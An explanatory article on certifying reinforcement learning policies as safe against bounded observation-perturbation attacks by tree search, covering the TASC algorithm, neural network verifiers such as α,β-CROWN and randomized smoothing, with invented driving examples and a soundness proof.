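# Certifying the safety of a reinforcement learning policy under bounded observation attacks by tree search

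## The attack, the safety requirement and why the possible futures form a tree

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated road, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns an observation into an action. Researchers have trained policies to control robots, trade securities and drive cars. Most recent policies are neural networks, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output. Such a change might make a driving policy output "hold speed" when it should output "brake".

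Certification by tree search can prove that no such change, up to a stated size, leads to an accident within a stated number of steps. The method lists and checks every course of events that an attacker could cause. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2024) presents a version aimed at safety, an algorithm called TASC, which was first made public in December 2022.

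For a car that must not collide, the true state is the actual condition of the environment, including the car's position and speed and the positions of other vehicles. The policy receives only an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and uses it to pick one action from a short list. Many policies compute a score for each action and take the action with the highest score. This score, called the action value or Q-value, estimates the total future reward if the car takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. To change the action such a policy takes, an attacker has to change which action scores highest.

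The safety requirement is that the car must never enter the unsafe set, which here contains every true state in which the car touches something. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik stress that one can define safety only on true states. A doctored image may show an empty road while the car is hitting a truck, and no rule about images would detect the collision. They also separate safety from reward, because a reward usually mixes safety with efficiency, and a fast but dangerous drive can score well. The verification horizon is the number of future steps for which the requirement must hold.

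### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual formal model of the attack comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their example is a car that plans its route from a GPS position. An error in the reading does not move the car, but a policy that trusts the reading may steer into a wall. In general, write sₜ for the true state at step t, oₜ for the correct observation of it, and δₜ for the perturbation that the attacker adds. One step then runs as follows:

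- the policy π receives oₜ + δₜ, where ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε;
- it picks the action aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ);
- the environment moves from the true state to the next one, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation bound, the largest change allowed at each step. With the maximum norm, ε limits the change to each number in the observation separately, so no pixel in an image may become brighter or darker by more than ε. With the Euclidean norm, ε limits the combined size of all the changes to that observation. The attacker may know the policy completely and may interfere at every step.

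The attacker may change the agent's observations but not the environment. Other researchers study an opponent who pushes the robot, or friction or mass that differs from what the designers expected, and those changes act on the true state directly. Observation attacks remain an active subject. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, studies bounded changes to what the agent observes.

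### The certification problem

Fix a starting state, a horizon of H steps and an unsafe set U. For a given ε, either some sequence of perturbations within the bound takes the car into U during those H steps, or none does. An attacker with a larger bound can do everything that an attacker with a smaller one can, so the safe values of ε form an unbroken range that starts at zero (provided the car is safe when nobody interferes). The certification problem is to find where that range ends:

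ε* = sup { ε : s₁, …, s_H all stay outside U for every δ₀, …, δ_{H−1} with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε }

Here "sup" means that every bound below ε* is safe and every bound above it is unsafe. In practice a search rarely finds ε* exactly. It returns a certified bound, a number for which it has proved safety and which may be lower than ε*. Underestimating ε* is tolerable because the car is still at least as hard to attack as the proof shows.

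### From perturbations to action sequences

No program can try every possible attack, because an attack consists of H choices of δₜ, and each δₜ can take infinitely many values even when the observation is a single number.

In the three lines above, the perturbation δₜ enters only in the policy's input, and the environment responds only to the action. Two perturbations that cause the same action in a given state therefore lead to the same next state. So at each state, one needs to know only the possible-action set, which contains every action that some perturbation within ε would cause. (Computing this set is a separate problem.) The starting state gets one branch for each possible action, and simulating each action gives the state it leads to. Repeating this at every new state until the branches are H steps long produces a tree. Every attack within the bound follows one path through the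 tree, and every path corresponds to some attack, because earlier perturbations don't restrict later ones. The policy is safe up to the horizon exactly when no state in the tree belongs to U.

An invented example shows how large the reduction is. A car travels at 15 metres per second towards a parked vehicle 53 metres ahead. Each step lasts one second. The policy receives a reading of the gap, brakes if the reading is below 35 metres and otherwise holds its speed. Braking cuts the speed by 5 metres per second, and the car travels at the new speed for the whole step. Without an attack, the gap shrinks to 38, 23, 13 and then 8 metres, where the car stops. An attacker can falsify each reading by up to ε metres over a horizon of five steps.

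| Value of ε at which the sequence becomes possible | Action sequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | hold, hold, brake, brake, brake | stops 8 m short |
| just above 3 m | hold, brake, brake, brake, brake | stops 23 m short |
| 7 m | hold, brake, hold, brake, brake | stops 13 m short |
| 12 m | hold, hold, hold, brake | collision at the fourth step |

Two actions and five steps give 32 possible action sequences. For any ε below 12 metres, the attacker can cause at most three of them, and all three are harmless. Checking these three is therefore enough to show that the policy is safe against infinitely many sequences of false readings, and ε* is 12 metres.

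The idea predates TASC. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that if the policy and environment are both deterministic, following all possible action sequences gives a bound on the reward under the worst attack, but noted that the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the run. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a search over a growing tree of trajectories, again to certify reward.

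An attacker gains nothing against such a tree by adapting to the agent's responses. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) treats adaptation as the central difficulty of the field, since an attacker can watch how the agent responded earlier and adjust the next perturbation. The agents in that paper add random noise to their own observations, so an attacker can learn something by watching them. When nothing is random, an attacker who knows the policy and the environment can work out every response in advance, and any strategy, adaptive or not, produces one path in the tree.

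Kumar and colleagues also limit the attacker differently, by setting one budget B for the whole episode. The squared sizes of all the perturbations must sum to at most B². A large perturbation early on leaves less of the budget for later ones, so the attacker may be unable to cause some of the paths in the tree. A certificate for ε = B at every step still holds, because no single perturbation can be larger than B, but it may be more conservative than necessary.

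Everything above assumes a deterministic policy that uses only the current observation and chooses from finitely many actions. It also assumes a finite horizon, a known starting state, and a deterministic environment that one can simulate from any state. Finally, it assumes that the attacker alters only observations, by at most ε at each step.

### Why one step at a time is not enough

A simpler test would check at each state along the nominal trajectory (the path the car follows when nobody interferes) whether any perturbation within ε could change the action. If none could, the nominal trajectory is the only possible one, and checking its safety is enough to decide whether the policy is safe under attack. This test is sound but can be very strict. The invented car passes it only up to 3 metres, because beyond that a false reading can make it brake one second early. Braking early does no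 harm, and the tree certifies every bound below 12 metres.

Measurements on trained policies also suggest that an attack can change an agent's actions without harming its performance. Oikarinen and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong and proved that, at 89.4% of steps, no perturbation of 1/255 of the brightness range would change its action. Such a perturbation might therefore have changed about one action in ten, yet the agent kept the full score of 21 points under every attack they tried, including some five times as large. A changed action does no harm if it is as good as the original. On other games, some attacked agents scored slightly higher than undisturbed ones, although gains of that size could be due to chance. These results concern game scores, but the same reasoning applies to collisions.

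A weaker test that checks only whether each possible action keeps the very next state outside the unsafe set can miss actions that make a collision unavoidable. At ε = 12 metres, the fatal action is to hold speed when the parked vehicle is 23 metres away. One second later the car is still 8 metres short of the vehicle, so the action passes the test. But even with the brakes on, the car then travels another 10 metres and hits the vehicle.

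Small errors can also add up. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) put an agent on a grid with a goal and several traps, and let an attacker misreport the agent's position by one cell at each step. The agent walked straight to the goal when it was not attacked, but repeatedly ran into a trap when it was. Its policy was an exact table, not a neural network, so function approximation error did not cause the failure.

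Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still violate safety through compounding errors. In the setting described here, this can happen if the local robustness test allows some change of action, or if the test covers only a sample of states and the attacker steers the car to others. If the attack cannot change the action at any state along the way, there are no errors to compound.

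### What a failed attack proves

The most common way to judge robustness is to attack the policy. A successful attack finds a sequence of perturbations that causes a violation, which proves that ε* is no larger than the bound the attack used. A failed attack proves nothing about ε*, because the attacker tried only some of infinitely many possible sequences, and a better attacker might have found one that causes a violation. A certificate gives a lower bound on ε*, which attacks cannot provide.

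This matters in practice because attacks keep improving. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues compared an existing attack, then considered strong, with one they had trained by reinforcement learning. Such training is possible because, once the policy is fixed, only the attacker has decisions left to make. On two simulated walking robots, the older attack brought the robot to a halt with a small positive reward, while the trained attack made it move backwards, away from its goal, for a large negative reward. Anyone relying on the older attack would have badly underestimated the possible damage. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar problem with defences, in which agents that had been considered state of the art for robustness turned out to be vulnerable to a different kind of perturbation. Wu, Li and colleagues give this contest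 between attackers and defenders as their reason for wanting certificates.

Another Pong agent of Oikarinen and colleagues, trained without any defence, shows that a failed attack can be weak evidence of safety. Under a standard attack, it kept its perfect score of 21 at perturbations of 1/255 and 3/255, but its average score fell to about −18 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues also made a pessimistic estimate for 1/255 by having the agent take, at every step, the worst action that their calculation could not rule out. The agent lost every point, scoring −21. A real attacker might not be able to do the same, because the calculation may have left in some actions that no perturbation of that size would cause. The agent's worst-case score at 1/255 could therefore be anywhere from −21 to 21.

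### Soundness and completeness

How much a tree search can prove therefore depends on how accurate its possible-action sets are. The program that computes the set at a single observation is called the verifier. It is sound if the set contains every action that an attacker within the bound could cause, and complete if the set contains no other actions.

The verifier must be sound. If it leaves out an action that the attacker can cause, the search never visits the states that follow from that action and would miss a collision there. With a sound verifier, the search is also sound, meaning it never declares a policy safe when an attack within the bound could make it unsafe.

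Incompleteness only makes the search slower and its result less precise. Suppose a sound but incomplete verifier, given the invented car at ε = 4 metres, lists "hold" as possible when the gap is 23 metres, although a false reading would have to be off by 12 metres to cause it. The search follows that branch, reaches a collision that no attacker with that limit could cause, and does not certify 4 metres. The certified bound is then too low, and the tree is larger than necessary. Designers often accept this because, as Marzari and colleagues note, deciding exactly what a neural network can output over a region of inputs is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that stays fast as the network grows.

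## Finding every action an attacker could cause at one step

A verifier must consider the whole region of allowed observations to compute the set of possible actions at a node, because testing perturbations one by one can never rule an action out. Some verifiers compute a range for each action's score over that region. Others determine for each action whether any observation in the region would make the policy choose it. A third approach replaces the policy with an averaged version whose scores provably change only slowly as the observation changes.

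### Ranges for the action values

Suppose a verifier has computed these ranges for a driving policy in one state, each valid for every perturbation within ε:

| Action | Lowest Q-value | Highest Q-value | In the possible-action set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 0.62 | 0.80 | yes |
| keep speed | 0.55 | 0.70 | yes |
| accelerate | 0.20 | 0.48 | no |

Braking scores at least 0.62 whatever the attacker does, and accelerating scores at most 0.48, so the policy will never accelerate here. Keeping speed could score as much as 0.70, so the verifier cannot exclude it. Oikarinen and colleagues give the general rule:

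possible actions = { a : upper(a) ≥ max_b lower(b) }

An action that fails this test has an upper bound below some other action's lower bound, so the other action outscores it under every allowed perturbation. The rule therefore never discards an action that an attacker could cause. The set is also never empty, because the action that the policy takes without an attack always passes. But the rule can keep actions that no allowed perturbation would cause. For example, the perturbation that raises "keep speed" to 0.70 may also raise "brake" to 0.78, in which case the car still brakes.

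The lower bounds can also serve as a defence. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes a method called CARRL, in which the agent takes the action with the highest guaranteed worst-case value, which here is braking. CARRL changes the policy, though, while a tree search has to analyse the original policy.

### From intervals to α,β-CROWN

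A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. In many networks, the neuron then applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Interval bound propagation carries a range through these layers instead of a single number. To find the smallest possible sum at a neuron, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. For the largest sum, it does the opposite. The calculation is sound and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Its weakness is that it treats the inputs of a neuron as if the attacker could set each one independently, although they all depend on the same observation.

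A small invented network shows the effect. The observation is a single number x, which the attacker can place anywhere from −1 to 1. Braking always scores 0.6, and accelerating scores

Q(accelerate) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

This score is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It never reaches 0.6, so the car always brakes. Interval propagation bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5, which puts the score between −1 and 1. The upper bound of 1 requires x to be 1 in one neuron and at most 0.5 in the other, which is impossible. Because the bound is above 0.6, accelerating stays in the possible-action set.

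Linear relaxation avoids some of this by keeping each neuron's dependence on x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least α(x − 0.5), so

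Q(accelerate) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

Every allowed α gives a valid bound. The best choice is α = 1/4, because the terms in x then cancel and leave 0.75. This is better than 1 but still above 0.6.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by dividing the problem into cases. If x is negative, both ReLUs output zero, so the score is zero. If x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x, and the lower line for the other neuron with α = 1/2 gives a bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The score is at most 0.5 in both cases, so the attacker cannot make the policy accelerate.

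| Method | Range for accelerating | Accelerating in the set (braking scores 0.6)? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −1 to 1 | yes |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | −0.5 to 0.75 | yes |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0 to 0.5 | no |

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates these steps for large networks. It came first in the competition described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent, and the β for multipliers that include each split's condition in the bound. The program runs on graphics processors and can bound many cases in parallel. On smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a general optimisation solver. For 2025 its developers added a step that discards parts of a case once the bounds have settled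 them. They report that this more than halved the time needed to verify stability proofs for neural controllers.

If time runs out before the splitting has determined whether an attacker could cause an action, the verifier has to keep that action in the set. Stopping early therefore makes the analysis less precise, but it remains sound.

### Comparing the scores under the same perturbation

Even perfect ranges can mislead, because they describe each score separately, while the policy compares scores that come from the same perturbed observation. This is easy to see in the "dueling" network that many Q-learning agents use, which adds two parts to get each Q-value. V estimates how good the situation is and is the same for all actions, while the advantage estimates how much better or worse a particular action is.

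Suppose an attacker can move V anywhere between 0 and 1, the advantage of braking between 0.10 and 0.15, and the advantage of keeping speed between 0 and 0.05. The Q-value then ranges from 0.10 to 1.15 for braking and from 0 to 1.05 for keeping speed. Because these ranges overlap, the rule above retains both actions. But V is the same in both Q-values, so it cancels when they are compared. Braking's Q-value is always at least 0.05 higher, so no attack within the bound can make the car keep its speed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore bound only the advantages for such networks.

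Other networks have no separate V, but their action scores usually share all layers except the last, so much of an attack's effect on one score is common to the others. A verifier can use this by adding an output that computes Q(a) − Q(b) and bounding it directly. If the upper bound is negative, b always scores higher than a, and the verifier can exclude a. With exact bounds, this test excludes every action that comparing separate ranges would exclude, and possibly more, because the maximum of Q(a) − Q(b) is never more than the maximum of Q(a) minus the minimum of Q(b).

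Comparing every pair of actions takes more bounds than treating the actions separately. With 18 actions, the verifier needs 306 bounds, one for each ordered pair, instead of 36. Comparing each action only with the one the policy takes without an attack needs 17 bounds and is still sound.

Loose bounds can completely change the verdict on a real policy. One agent that Oikarinen and colleagues tested on the Atari game RoadRunner averaged 44,300 points under a standard attack of 1/255 of the brightness range. It scored zero on the pessimistic estimate described earlier for Pong, although some of the gap may exist because the attack was weak. The bounds ruled out all but one action at only 60% of the steps. Another agent, which the researchers had trained to keep the bounds tight (a later section covers such training), lost no points on the same estimate.

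### Exact answers and the least noise that causes an action

To remove all spurious branches, a verifier has to determine, for each action a, whether some observation within ε gives a the highest score. Comparing a with the other actions one at a time isn't always enough. For example, three actions might score x, −x and −0.1, with x anywhere between −1 and 1. The third action beats the first when x is below −0.1 and beats the second when x is above 0.1, so it never beats both. Pairwise checks can't exclude it, but comparing it with both other actions at once can.

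The program nnenum answers such questions exactly for ReLU networks. It represents the allowed observations as a region with flat sides and pushes the region through the network. Weighted sums only stretch, turn and shift the region, so nnenum can follow them without error. At each ReLU, it checks whether the neuron's input can be both positive and negative within the region. If so, it cuts the region in two where the input is zero and follows both pieces. Otherwise, the ReLU is linear over the region and no cut is needed. At the end, nnenum uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether any piece contains an output in which a scores highest. To avoid unnecessary cuts, it tries faster approximations before the exact calculation.

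If the answer is yes, the solver also returns a counterexample, an observation that makes the policy choose a. Running the policy on this observation confirms that the branch is real. If the answer is no, the branch is impossible. However, each undecided ReLU may double the number of pieces, so twenty can produce about a million. This growth is how the problem's NP-hardness shows up in practice.

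The exact approach and bound propagation overlap. Marzari and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN can also give complete answers if it keeps splitting until every case is settled or passes the remaining cases to an exact solver.

Repeating the question with different values of ε gives the least perturbation that causes an action. An action that is possible at one bound is possible at every larger one, so a binary search works. Consider the invented car when the parked vehicle is 23 metres away. The policy brakes if the reading is below 35 metres, and an attacker wants it to hold speed. Suppose the search starts with the knowledge that 0 metres is too little and 16 metres is enough:

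- at 8 metres the solver finds no suitable reading, so the threshold lies between 8 and 16;
- at 12 metres it finds one (23 + 12 = 35), so the threshold lies between 8 and 12;
- at 10, 11 and 11.5 metres it again finds none.

After five calls, the threshold lies between 11.5 and 12 metres. A safety proof can use the lower end, since the solver has shown that no error up to 11.5 metres makes the car hold its speed. With errors of up to 12 metres allowed, the solver found a false reading that makes the car hold its speed. Each further call halves the remaining interval, so ten more calls shrink it about a thousandfold.

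Knowing every action's threshold is more useful than knowing the possible-action set at one value of ε, because the set at any other bound consists of the actions whose thresholds lie at or below that bound. A search that raises ε gradually can therefore store the thresholds instead of calling the solver again at nodes it has already visited.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing may still provide a certificate for networks that are too large for these calculations. It makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and averages the results. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the average only slightly, even if the network itself is erratic.

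In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues apply this to action values. They draw the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each number in the observation. Write Q̃(a) for the average value of action a, and rank the actions so that a₁ has the highest average, a₂ the next highest and so on. If all values lie between V_min and V_max, let

qᵢ = (Q̃(aᵢ) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

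so that each qᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The radius for the k-th alternative action is then

r_k = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1})]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. If the Euclidean size of the perturbation is below r_k, the smoothed policy can only take one of its top k actions.

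The formula holds because, under Gaussian noise, a perturbation of size ε can change Φ⁻¹(qᵢ) by at most ε/σ for any network with bounded output. In the worst case, this value falls by ε/σ for the leading action and rises by ε/σ for a rival. The two values cannot meet until 2ε/σ equals the initial gap between them, and solving for ε gives r_k.

Take σ = 0.1, a value range from 0 to 1 and average values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Φ⁻¹ turns these into 0.524, 0.253 and −0.524, so

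r₁ = 0.05 × (0.524 − 0.253) ≈ 0.014

r₂ = 0.05 × (0.524 + 0.524) ≈ 0.052

When ε is below 0.014, the action cannot change. Between 0.014 and 0.052 the search has to follow two branches, and from 0.052 upwards it has to follow all three. Like the thresholds from a binary search, the radii give the branches for every ε. But they are only lower bounds on the true thresholds, so some of these branches may be impossible.

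The formula uses the range of the Q-network's values, which is unknown in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a large set of states and clip any value that falls outside. The radii are still valid if the estimate is poor, as long as the policy in use clips its values in the same way, but they can be small. If the range in the example were 0 to 10 and the averages stayed the same, r₁ would fall from 0.014 to 0.004.

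The averages are also estimates, because a program can only draw finitely many noisy copies. Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, to get a lower bound on the leading action's value and an upper bound on its rival's. They then put these bounds into the formula. If each bound is to hold with 95% confidence, r₁ in the example shrinks to 0.010 with 10,000 copies and to 0.003 with 1,000. The certificate is therefore statistical and has some chance of being wrong at each node, and these chances add up over the many nodes of a tree.

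The certified radii also hold only for the smoothed policy, which takes the action with the highest average value. The original trained policy may behave differently under the same attack, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the smoothed policy, which needs many network evaluations per decision. The smoothed policy may also perform worse. More noise makes the averages steadier, but it brings the values of different actions closer together and can hide details that the policy needs.

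How much noise a policy tolerates depends on the task. Wu and colleagues measured r₁ at every step for agents from nine training methods, using a procedure they call CROP-LoAct. In the game Freeway, some agents still worked with σ as high as 1.0. In Pong, values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all of them. The radii in Pong also rose and fell regularly. Wu and colleagues link this to the course of the game and mention that the agent is confident when the ball is flying towards the paddle. A tree for Pong would therefore branch mainly at the steps where r₁ is small.

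The choice of norm also matters. A Euclidean bound of 0.052 lets an attacker change one pixel by 5.2% of the brightness range. If the attacker changes all pixels of an 84-by-84 image equally, the bound allows only 0.06% each, far less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. A radius that seems large enough for a policy with four sensor readings can therefore offer almost no protection against an attack on a whole image.

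### Policies that first estimate the state from an image

Many driving systems have two parts. A perception network turns a camera image into a predicted state, such as the distance and speed of the car ahead, and a smaller policy network uses these few numbers to choose an action. The attacker changes the image, so the perturbation affects the policy only through the predicted state.

Wu and colleagues handle this case in TASC with two rounds of bounding. They first compute how far an attack on the image can move each number in the predicted state. These ranges form a box that contains every prediction the attacker could cause. They then bound the policy's action values over the box and keep every action whose value could be the highest.

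If ε limits the change to each pixel, α,β-CROWN can compute the box. If ε limits the Euclidean size of the change, the box comes from median smoothing, in which the system predicts each number many times from noisy copies of the image and takes the median. Under an attack of size ε, that median must stay between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the predictions from the correct image. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If 31% of the noisy predictions put the car ahead closer than 22 metres and 69% put it closer than 24, no such attack can move the median outside 22 to 24 metres. Unlike the formula for averages, this bound needs no estimate of the output range, and a few extreme predictions hardly affect it. As with all smoothing, the guarantee applies to the smoothed system and holds at a given confidence level.

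Dividing the calculation makes the second round easy, since the policy network is small and has few inputs. But the box can add impossible branches because it ignores connections between the predicted numbers. For example, a policy might brake if the car would be within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead after one more second. Suppose the attacker can move the predicted gap between 21 and 25 metres and the predicted closing speed between 13 and 17 metres per second, but the perception network always predicts a gap in metres that is 8 more than the speed. Every prediction the attacker can cause then leaves 8 metres after one second, and the car brakes. But the box also contains a gap of 25 metres with a speed of 13, which leaves 12 metres, so the verifier has to list "keep speed" as possible even though no attacker can cause it.

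Verifying the two networks as one would preserve such connections, but the problem would be much larger. The 2025 competition included a related task in which a single network joined an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its only inputs were the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the scene. A proof about this network covers the image changes that the generator can produce, but not arbitrary changes to individual pixels.

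### What current verifiers can handle

Kaulen and colleagues list benchmark networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The largest is VGGNet16, an image classifier whose verification tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Verifiers can't always prove the properties these benchmarks ask about. The image classifiers in the competition's main track had a few million parameters. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, resembles the policies in this field because it chooses among a few steering commands. Its networks have only 13,000 parameters and five inputs.

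Ordinary engineering software can now verify networks of that last kind. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the verifier from MATLAB, starting with MATLAB's first release of 2026. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on ACAS Xu and on policies for balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft into formation, all fully connected ReLU networks. Many tools performed about equally well on ACAS Xu. On the other policies, programs based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew.

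That comparison matters more to a tree search than the size of the largest network, because the search needs at least one query per node. The competition allowed 100 seconds for each query about its vision transformers. At that rate, one query for each node of a 10,000-node tree could take more than eleven days.

A search also cannot rely on every tool that reports a property as "verified". SobolBox, a 2025 entry, samples the inputs and may report that a property holds without having proved it. NNV, another entry, has an extra mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one, and one benchmark is designed to expose unsound verifiers.

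Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, remain difficult to verify, partly because they multiply input-dependent values together and use smooth functions. Splitting the input region into pieces can make a ReLU network exactly linear on each piece, but this does not work for transformers. α,β-CROWN accepts transformers, but the two vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers had deliberately shrunk them because verification is so hard. When a policy has memory, its action also depends on an internal state shaped by earlier observations. Marzari and colleagues point out that existing tools tend to include internal states that no real history could produce, so the tools list actions that the policy would never take.

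## Searching the tree at successively larger perturbation bounds: the TASC algorithm

A possible-action set applies to one observation at one value of ε. To certify a whole drive, a program has to build a tree from such sets, check every state in it, and repeat this for larger values of ε until it finds a crash. Wu and colleagues' TASC algorithm raises ε in small steps and reuses the results of earlier checks.

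### The steps of the search

TASC needs a policy, a starting state, a horizon of H steps, a verifier and a simulator. For every state it reaches, the simulator has to supply the true state, which the search tests for safety, and the correct observation, which the verifier needs. TASC also needs a schedule, a fixed list of increasing perturbation bounds such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. It then works as follows:

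1. Run the policy for H steps without an attack. If this nominal trajectory enters the unsafe set, stop, because the policy is unsafe even at ε = 0.
2. Take the next ε from the schedule and compute the possible-action set at each state along the trajectory.
3. Where a set contains a new action, simulate that action and then let the policy continue undisturbed until the horizon.
4. Compute the possible-action sets along the new path as well, and branch off again wherever they contain another new action.
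5. If any simulated state is unsafe, stop and return the previous ε. If no branches are left and every state is safe, ε is certified, and the search goes back to step 2.

The search is depth first, so it explores everything that can follow one action before moving to the next. It also skips any subtree whose action sets have not changed since the previous ε, because that subtree contains the same states.

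Letting the policy continue undisturbed after a new action takes little compute, because it requires only ordinary runs of the policy and no calls to the verifier. It also quickly shows whether one wrong action is enough to cause a crash. The order of the branches affects only how soon the search finds an unsafe state. To certify a safe bound, the search has to visit the whole tree for that bound, whatever the branch order.

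### A three-step example

In this invented example, a car either brakes (B) or keeps its speed (K) at each step of a three-step horizon. The car crashes if it keeps its speed twice in a row. Without an attack, the policy always brakes. Each state in the table is named after the actions that led to it, so BK is the state after braking and then keeping speed.

| State | Least ε that makes the policy keep speed there | Least ε that brings the car to this state |
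|---|---|---|
| start | 0.03 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 |
| K | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| BB | 0.08 | 0 |
| BK | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| KB | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The full tree has 15 nodes: the start, two states after one step, four after two steps and eight after three. With a schedule that rises in steps of 0.01, the search runs like this:

| ε | New possible action | States simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | start, B, BB, BBB | safe |
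| 0.01 | none | none | safe |
| 0.02 | none | none | safe |
| 0.03 | K at the start | K, KB, KBB | safe |
| 0.04 | K in state K | KK | crash, so return 0.03 |

TASC certifies 0.03 after visiting 7 of the 15 nodes. The eighth node it visits is the crash, and it never reaches the other seven. A test that required every action to stay the same would certify only 0.02, because at 0.03 an attacker can change the first action.

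An error of 0.01 is enough to cause a crash at BK, but an attacker needs 0.05 to bring the car there. The ε needed for a sequence of actions is the largest of the thresholds along it, not their sum, because the attacker may use the full ε at every step. Keeping speed twice at the start therefore takes 0.04, the larger of 0.03 and 0.04. Braking once and then keeping speed twice takes 0.05. These are the only ways to crash within three steps, so the true limit ε* is 0.04.

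When TASC stops at an unsafe state, it also has the sequence of actions that leads there. A designer can see from the sequence KK that the policy's first two decisions are the ones to improve, and that making the policy more robust in BK would not raise the limit.

### Which parts of the tree the search may skip

The last step of the example shows that the skip rule must be applied with care. When ε rises from 0.03 to 0.04, the possible actions at the start are still B and K, and the action sets at B and BB don't change either. Only the action set at K changes. K is off the nominal trajectory, and the change there leads directly to the crash.

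Wu and colleagues state the rule as a comparison of the action sets at a single node. A search that followed this wording literally would find no change anywhere on the nominal trajectory, skip everything else and wrongly certify a bound of 0.04. The proof that TASC is sound requires a stricter rule, under which the search recomputes the action set at every state it has expanded and skips a subtree only if no set in it has changed.

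The stricter rule saves simulation steps but not calls to the verifier. To certify a bound of 0.03 in the example, TASC simulates six steps and calls the verifier 11 times: three times at 0.01, three times at 0.02 and five times at 0.03. For a large neural network, these calls may well take most of the time.

Some of these calls are unnecessary. Once the set at a state contains every action, it cannot grow, so the start of the example needs no more calls after 0.03. At other states, the verifier has to test only the actions not yet in the set.

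### Why a certified bound is safe

Let A(s, ε) be the set of actions an attacker can cause in state s, and let Â(s, ε) be the set the verifier returns. The verifier is sound if Â(s, ε) always contains A(s, ε).

Wu and colleagues show that a sound verifier makes TASC sound. Suppose the search has certified a bound ε_k, and take any attack within that bound. The argument follows the attacked car through the tree:

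- The car begins at the root of the tree, because the starting state is known.
- Suppose that after t steps it is in a state sₜ that the search has checked. The next perturbation causes some action aₜ. This action belongs to A(sₜ, ε_k) and therefore also to Â(sₜ, ε_k), so the search has followed it.
- The environment is deterministic, so the car enters exactly the state that the simulator produced for aₜ. The search has checked that state too and found it safe.

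Applying the last two points at each step up to the horizon shows that the car never leaves the tree and therefore never enters the unsafe set. The same holds for every bound below ε_k.

The proof requires a known starting state. The certificate of 0.03 in the example applies to a car that begins at the root. It would not hold for a car that begins in BK, where an error of 0.01 causes a crash one step later. The third point relies on determinism. If keeping speed could also lead to a state that the simulator did not produce, the car could leave the tree, and the search would not have checked what happens next.

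The second point also assumes that the policy uses only the current observation. If the policy remembered earlier observations, an attacker could influence the present action through perturbations made several steps earlier. A set computed from the current observation alone might then leave out an action that the attacker could cause.

In the preprint's formulation, certification begins at the state after the known initial state. To include an attack on the first real observation, one can add a dummy initial state from which every action leads to the real one.

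### How close the certified bound is to the true limit

An algorithm that always returned zero would be sound but useless. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a second result, for a verifier that is also complete, meaning that Â(s, ε) contains only actions from A(s, ε). The preprint's definition of completeness repeats the condition for soundness, but the proof uses the converse given here.

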